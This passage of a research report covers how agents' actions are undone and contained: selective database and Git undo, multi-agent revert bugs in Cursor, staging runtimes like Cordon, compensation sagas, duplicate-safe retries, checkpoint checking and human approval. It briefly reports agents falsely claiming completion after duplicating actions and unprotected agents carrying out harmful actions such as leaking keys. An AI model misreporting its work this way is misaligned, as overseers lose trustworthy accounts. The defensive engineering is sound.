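`UPDATE customers SET discount = 10 WHERE id = 7 AND discount = 30`

This command changes the discount only if it is still 30%. In the experiments, such commands reversed the agent's change when nobody had made a later edit or when the later edit was in another row. When someone had changed the same row, the commands did nothing and the later value survived.

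Undo in Git failed in two less obvious ways. The experimenters used a soft reset, which moves a branch back to an earlier commit (a saved set of changes) without altering the files. This normally reversed the agent's commit, but if the agent had committed partway through a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files and the branch but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Anyone who then committed the files would create an ordinary commit, with no record that the other branch was already included. Waghmare and Sufi had labeled Git commits R1, and they concluded that the label needs a condition for this case.

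The other failure occurred when a contributor had made a commit after the agent's. The command removed the latest commit from the branch, which was the contributor's, and kept the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. A guard prevented this by refusing the undo if the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

Some human work isn't in any saved version, so an agent that shares a colleague's browser could destroy a draft that no later merge can bring back. In the browser experiments, the tested program closed and reopened a tab containing a half-written draft. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. The researchers operated Safari differently, so the browser may not fully explain this difference. None of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. All three restored the draft when the page itself saved every change on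 the computer.

In the file, Git and database tests, the edits came one at a time. On a live sheet, a colleague might change a discount after the repair checks it but before the repair writes the old value back. Waghmare and Sufi didn't test this case. A conditional command like the one above should avoid the problem if the database performs the check and the change as a single step.

### When one agent's undo reverts another's work

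People who run several agents in the same project have already lost work in this way, and some have complained about it on the user forum of the code editor Cursor. Those complaints predate Cursor's renaming to Grok Build in November 2026, which Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

One thread, *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, concerns Cursor version 2.0.34, built on October 29, 2025. A user with several agents open undid one agent's changes and found that Cursor had undone every agent's changes, even in a different document. Cursor replied that this appeared to be a "critical regression" and suggested checking whether version 2.0.40 had fixed it. Nobody confirmed a fix before the thread closed.

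In another thread, *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*, Cursor's staff explained one way that work gets lost. Agents running in parallel on the same computer shared one set of files. Cursor saved copies of individual files for each chat, and reverting a chat restored those copies, overwriting anything other agents had since written to the same files. Staff called this a known limitation and gave no date for a fix. This overwriting explains losses within a shared file, but not the loss of a separate document that the earlier report described.

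Users in that thread asked for a way to revert one task at a time, with a preview of any overlapping edits. A preview would also help with the customer sheet, because it would show the three negotiated discounts before the undo overwrote them.

Undo can also remove too little. *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* reports that a version from March 2026 reverted the main agent's changes but left in place the changes made by subagents it had started. To undo a task properly, the software has to revert the work an agent delegated while keeping the work of unrelated agents in the same files.

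### What it costs to keep agents apart

Cursor's staff advised people to put parallel agents on separate branches or in separate worktrees, which are working copies of the same project. If an agent goes wrong before anyone merges its branch, the company can delete the branch without losing anyone else's work. After the merge, deleting the branch no longer undoes the agent's changes.

Merging often causes conflicts. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merges of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by coding agents, and 27.67% had conflicts. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, merged pairs of pull requests that had been open at the same time. Of the pairs written by two different coding agents, 41.7% conflicted. Both figures come from public code projects, so they are only a rough guide to conflicts in an office sheet.

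A merge without conflicts can still produce a wrong result. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that separate worktrees don't show whether two changes are compatible. Suppose one agent converts the discounts from percentages to fractions, while another adds a price formula that expects percentages. The agents change different cells, so the merge succeeds, but every price is wrong. Undo has the same weakness, because reversing the conversion later would break any formula that someone had written for fractions.

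Branches also take effort to manage. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied 14 people who worked with parallel coding agents and found that 11 divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One participant used only one branch at a time because several became too confusing.

Running several agents can also take more time and money. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, gave a manager agent and up to four engineer agents separate worktrees and had them write missing code for Python libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team scored 59.1%, compared with 53.1% for a single agent, but took more than twice as long and cost more than four times as much. Those figures include planning and coordination, so the worktrees account for only part of the difference.

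The alternative is to let agents share files but check each write before accepting it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which gives every file a version number and records which version each agent has read. STORM accepts an agent's write only if none of the files the agent has read have changed since. Otherwise, it shows the agent the changes and lets it try again.

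On the same type of task, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents in separate worktrees and 66.4% for a single agent. The advantage over worktrees was largest in projects whose files depended heavily on one another. The paper's figures imply a total cost of about $290 for STORM, $210 for worktrees and $66 for the single agent. With the two other models Liu and colleagues tried, STORM beat worktrees again, but its average per library was slightly below the single agent's.

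STORM prevents conflicts while agents work and doesn't undo anything. It wouldn't have stopped the second agent from quoting the wrong prices, because 30% was the sheet's current value when that agent read it. But a repair could use STORM's record of who read which version to list every agent that had read the sheet while it contained the false discounts, then check what those agents wrote afterwards. A colleague who opened the sheet in an ordinary browser would not appear on the list.

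A lighter option is to keep a change set for each agent, a list of everything the agent changed, with the old and new values. The company could then undo one agent's work without restoring whole files, as Cursor's users wanted. The EvoUndo test showed that the old values take up little space. Recording every change is difficult, because the list must include changes made by subagents and scripts.

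| Approach | When it helps | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate branches | Before anyone merges the bad work | Merge conflicts, and people don't see one another's changes until the merge | Changes that merge without conflict but don't work together |
| A change set for each agent | After agents have worked in the same files | Recording every write, including those of subagents and scripts | Later work that relied on the undone changes |
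| Three-way merging | After other people or agents have edited the same files | Keeping the earlier versions, and a person's time for each conflict | Decisions that people recorded somewhere else |

A branch would have helped with the customer sheet only if the company had kept the agent's 40 discounts in a draft copy until someone approved them. Once the discounts are in the shared sheet, the company needs both of the other approaches. The change set identifies the 40 cells the agent changed, and the merge separates the 37 that can go back to 10% from the 3 that the colleague has to decide on.

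## Effects that have left the system: holding back, compensating and confining

The merge determines what the customer sheet should contain, but the second agent's 12 quotes are already in the customers' inboxes. If the company deletes the messages from its Sent folder, it loses its own record of them, and the customers still have their copies. After a payment, the money is in someone else's account, and a refund requires a second payment. Disclosing a secret is even harder to undo. If an agent leaks a password, the company can change it so that the old one stops working, but it can't take back a price list that a competitor has already read.

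Effects that have left the system often can't be literally undone because, as *Always-On Agents* points out, they are in systems the agent doesn't own. A company can hold outside effects back until it has checked them, offset them afterwards, or keep the agent from causing them at all.

### Holding effects back until the task is checked

Holding an effect back is called staging. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that stages everything an agent does in a task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key (a password for programs), summarizes them, writes a note on how to fix the problem, and prepares a Slack message for the team on call. Each step is reasonable, but the message may expose the key to people who shouldn't have it. A filter that checks only the message can miss the key if the summary reworded or encoded it.

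Cordon deals with the task as follows:

1. It intercepts each tool call before the call takes effect and assigns it to a transaction, which groups all the steps of one task.
2. It makes local changes, such as the note, in shadow state, a separate version of the workspace. The agent can see these changes, but nobody else can.
3. It puts outward actions, such as the Slack message, in an outbox without sending them. Each entry records the destination, the content, the approval status and a unique ID.
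4. It builds a lineage graph that links each result to whatever the agent made from it. Here the links run from the log to the summary to the message.
5. It validates the whole task, checking the links, the local changes, the waiting messages and the agent's permissions together against the user's request and the company's policy.
6. If the task passes, Cordon commits it, which means that it copies the local changes into the real workspace and sends the messages. Otherwise it aborts and discards both. It can also hold one action until a person approves it.

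If the computer crashes during a commit, Cordon can use a list it wrote beforehand to finish or reverse the local changes. It won't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapters that imitated the existing defenses stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. Because the command ran in shadow state, Cordon could check what it had written before the real file changed.

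The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score shows that the design works as intended, but not how many unforeseen harms Cordon would stop. Staging didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on parts of one standard benchmark, and 100% with and without it on parts of another.

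Discarding staged work is fast. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon rolled back in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no stray changes, and let the task resume every time. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume. But these trials involve changes that exist only in an agent's shadow workspace. They are the easiest kind to repair because nobody else has seen them, so there are no later human edits, such as the colleague's corrected phone number, to preserve.

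### Harm that people recognize too late

If both agents had run under Cordon, and someone had written the component that stages changes to the online sheet, the first agent's 40 discounts would have waited in shadow state. A rule limiting how many discounts one task can change, similar to Cordon's limit on large deletions, would have stopped them. Without such a rule, the edits would have gone through, because the agent was allowed to edit discounts.

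The second agent then starts a new task and reads 30% from the real sheet. The lineage graph correctly links each quote to its discount, validation finds no secrets or missing permissions, and Cordon sends the 12 quotes. The prices look wrong only to someone who knows the customers, and by the time that person sees a quote, all 12 have left the outbox. Cordon's records can still identify the recipients, which helps with the next stage of the repair.

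The company could hold the quotes for a day after the task ends. This would help if someone looked at the sheet that day, but it would also delay every correct quote by a day. Some actions can't wait until the end of a task. An agent that books a flight may need the booking reference for its next step, and the airline issues it only after receiving the booking.

### Offsetting actions in reverse order

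If an effect has already left the system, the company needs a compensating action. The usual way to organize several of them is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into actions (T₁, T₂ and so on) and pairs each with a compensating action (C₁, C₂ and so on). If T₃ fails, the software runs C₂ and then C₁. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. Like the undo agent in STRATUS, the software works backwards in case later actions depend on earlier ones.

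An ordinary program's actions are known in advance, so a developer can write the recovery along with the program. This is harder for an agent, which often chooses its next action only after seeing the result of the last one.

*SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that plans the whole task first and pairs each operation with a compensating one. The system saves each operation's inputs, outputs and context so it can later work out what to offset, and it uses a dependency graph to order the compensations.

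*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its actions freely and records each tool call in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and compensates for everything in it. Developers can specify, for example, that `cancel_flight` reverses `book_flight` and that the cancellation needs the reference from the original booking. If they don't, RAC uses a language model to work this out.

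When the agent makes a call that changes a remote system, *Planarian* records the information it will need to offset that change. On a rollback, it runs the offsetting actions in reverse order and then restores local files.

Perera and colleagues tested rollback by having an agent book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three attempts and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method failed every time. This is weak evidence about which system is better, because the sample is tiny and Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's published code to get it running. But the results do suggest that cancelling two bookings is still difficult for an agent.

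RAC always rolls back everything, so it would undo the first agent's 20 correct merges along with the discounts. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a rule that would suit selective repair better. Its software records each compensation as a new step without deleting the old one, and rejects any compensation that would leave a valid record depending on an invalid one. If the company had already invoiced a customer at 30% off, it couldn't withdraw the discount without also dealing with the invoice.

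### When the offsetting action fails or does harm

In RAC's published procedure, if one compensating action fails, the software stops and reports the error to the user. Any actions it hadn't yet tried to compensate for stay in effect.

RAC also treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that RAC wouldn't raise an error every time a program printed a line of text, which can't be undone. But an email tool may also have no registered compensation. RAC would then skip the 12 quotes, and the company could believe the rollback was complete.

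Even a successful compensation can be expensive. *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?*, from WSO2, the software company where several of RAC's developers work, notes that cancelling a flight usually incurs a fee, which RAC doesn't take into account. An agent that compensates too readily could run up many such fees. When Perera and colleagues let SagaLLM run without limits on a scheduling task with a permanently broken machine, it replanned 10 times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary simulated compensations before giving up.

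A compensation can also cause harm. Suppose the company emails all 12 customers that the correct discount is 10%. If one of them has since negotiated 25% with the colleague, the email contradicts a promise the company may want to keep. If another was correctly quoted 30% under a separate agreement, the email gives them the wrong price. When the original message contained something confidential, asking the recipient to ignore it may lead them to read it more carefully. Someone should therefore check a correction carefully before it is sent, which nobody did with the second agent's quotes.

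The effects may also have spread to another organization. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers a task that passes to a letting agency's agent, which was not part of the user's original plan. A system that defines compensating actions in the plan can't provide that agent with instructions for what to do if the task fails. The paper proposes including these actions in the digital token that gives the agent its permissions, because only the token crosses between the organizations.

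### When nobody knows whether the action happened

A compensating action is another request over a network, and it can fail in a way that leaves its outcome unknown. Suppose the repair sends Harbor Foods a refund and the connection drops before the bank replies. The refund may or may not have gone through, so sending it again could pay Harbor Foods twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents deal with this kind of uncertainty, though not during compensation. It contains 36 workflows in eight areas of business, including payments, messaging and databases, and the main test uses 12 of them. An agent did each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault in which the service carried out the request but its acknowledgment never arrived. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent failed to recover from the fault or couldn't do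 the task in the first place.

In 2,880 pairs of runs, agents using two small Llama models succeeded 83.54% of the time when there was no fault. They recovered from the fault in only 46.72% of the tasks they could do, averaged over three recovery methods. The simplest method, which automatically repeated a failed call up to three times, produced a duplicate effect in 53.33% of trials.

Sah and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The keys in the table are the unique request IDs used to prevent accidental repeats.

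| Models | What happens after the lost acknowledgment | Recovered, of tasks done correctly without a fault | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama models | Automatic retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Two Llama models | Retry with a key, which only some services use | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Two commercial models | Automatic retry | 21.48% | 58.44% |
| Two commercial models | Retry with a key, which every service uses | 97.24% | 0% |

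The keys helped little in the second row because only three of the 12 workflows used services that checked them. Those three produced no duplicates. With automatic retries, the more capable commercial models did no better than the Llama models, because the software repeats the call whatever the model concludes.

The results are very different when the model can investigate first. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine models tools for checking what had happened and told them to perform each action exactly once. After a lost acknowledgment, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying.

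Checking before resending a request doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still on its way. The agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and then both arrive. The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of these episodes. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice without any error, because the models then had no reason to check. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

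Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Until a late request arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost, so an agent that always completes the task after a lost request must sometimes duplicate a late one. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of episodes, and episodes took 50 minutes on average. When every service accepted keys and the software attached them automatically, 94% of episodes had exactly one effect, and the average time fell to 1.5 minutes.

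The company should therefore give every refund or other compensation a key that stays the same across retries. The mail service in Li's benchmark, like much ordinary email software, doesn't accept such keys, so the company may need its own record of which customers have received a correction.

UndoBench also includes faults that interrupt an action halfway. In the four workflows that allowed this test, automatic retries never recovered a task, with or without keys. Checking before retrying recovered 25.89% of the tasks, all in one workflow where the agent could see what had already happened and finish the rest. Sah and colleagues define a category for faults during compensation but haven't tested it.

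### Restoring a checkpoint after someone has approved a purchase

Restoring an agent's saved state creates a related problem, which caused the earlier duplicate transfer to Bob. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) work out when it is safe to save an agent's state, split its work into alternative branches (fork), restore a saved state, and combine branches again (merge).

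In one example, an agent buying one laptop for a school reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes a payment to supplier R. The agent later restores the checkpoint in a branch to see what supplier L offers, then merges the branch into its current work. The restored files do not record the approval or the payment. If the agent relies on them, it might ask the school to approve the purchase again or buy a second laptop from L.

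The proposed runtime keeps a separate record that the agent can't change. Write r for reserving the budget, a for the approval, p_L and p_R for the payments, and s for authorizing shipment. The school's policy allows two complete sequences:

- r, a, p_L, s
- r, a, p_R, s

Suppose the agent asks to fork after the approval, when the record contains r and a. A purchase from either supplier is still permitted, so the runtime accepts the fork. Once the record also contains p_R, no permitted sequence includes p_L, so the runtime won't authorize a payment to L. If the restored branch reaches the approval step again, the runtime identifies it as the same approval and reuses the school's answer.

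For each requested fork, restore or merge, the checker lists every way the task could finish within the policy, given what has already happened. It removes any that could make a required result impossible to reach. If none remain, it rejects the request and gives a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the remaining ways. The runtime checks the record again just before the change takes effect, because another branch may have acted in the meantime.

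Two plans that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a software team's normal release requires approval before deployment, while an emergency release requires deployment first and a report afterwards. If the combined workflow must keep both plans possible, the checker rejects it, because allowing deployment first rules out the normal release and forbidding it rules out the emergency one.

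Zheng and colleagues proved that their checker gives the right answer, and they verified its core in Lean, a program for checking proofs. The result holds under these assumptions:

- Every tool call goes through the trusted runtime.
- The agent can't alter the runtime's record.
- The record shows which calls refer to the same real action, such as the same approval.
- Someone has registered the workflow, its required results and its policy in advance.
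- The task has a finite number of states at any moment.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet in an office. A school can write down the small set of rules for a purchase, but few companies have formally described how to update a customer sheet. The checker decides only what an agent may do next. It doesn't reverse the payment to R, and authorizing a payment doesn't guarantee that the money arrives.

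### When to limit access instead

A company can avoid some of this work by limiting what the agent can do, as GoEx does when it withholds credentials. WSO2 similarly advises that if an action is irreversible and has serious consequences, a person should approve it or the company shouldn't give the task to an agent.

A simple calculation shows when approvals are worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, h the cost of the harm that remains after the best available compensation, and a the cost of one approval, including the delay. Approval pays for itself if

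p × c × h > a.

Suppose 1 quote in 100 is wrong, a manager catches half of the wrong ones, and each wrong quote that goes out costs the company $400 even after an apology. Requiring the manager's approval then prevents an average of $2 of harm per quote, so it's worthwhile only if the manager's time and the delay cost less than $2 per quote. The harm that remains after compensation may be thousands of times higher for a leaked customer list, because compensation achieves so little. Better repair reduces the remaining harm from a wrong discount, but has almost no effect on the harm from a disclosed secret.

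c may be lower than managers expect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence of a particular problem. A manager who approves 12 neatly formatted quotes could miss the discount in the same way. If approvers catch few errors, removing the permission protects the company better than requiring approval, but the company also loses the useful work the agent would have done with it.

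In Chen and colleagues' Cordon experiments, the average workflow took 25.55 seconds without staging and 31.35 seconds when someone approved every risky action. Their figures imply that the approver answered within about 12 or 13 seconds. A manager in a meeting might take an hour, and the agent's task would have to wait. Rejecting risky actions reduced the average to 23.64 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. All 45 workflows were risky, so these times don't show how much staging would slow ordinary tasks.

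Automatic limits avoid the wait but can block useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that rejects an agent's change if it can't find a good enough way to reverse that change. In tests of six models in three kinds of customer service, the gate raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. On airline tasks, it raised a small Llama model's score from 0.291 to 0.473 but lowered the strongest model's from 0.660 to 0.541. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they show the limits' drawbacks more clearly than their benefits.

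Good undo tools can also make people less careful. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that when the reversible parts of a task become very easy to undo, people and agents start to treat the irreversible parts differently. A colleague who has seen the sheet restored several times might approve the quotes more quickly, even though restoring the sheet would not bring them back.

Limits can be partial. The second agent could write quotes for a person to send, or send them itself only when the price matches the customer's contract. If it had been able to send only three quotes before someone checked them, the company might have had to write to three customers instead of twelve.
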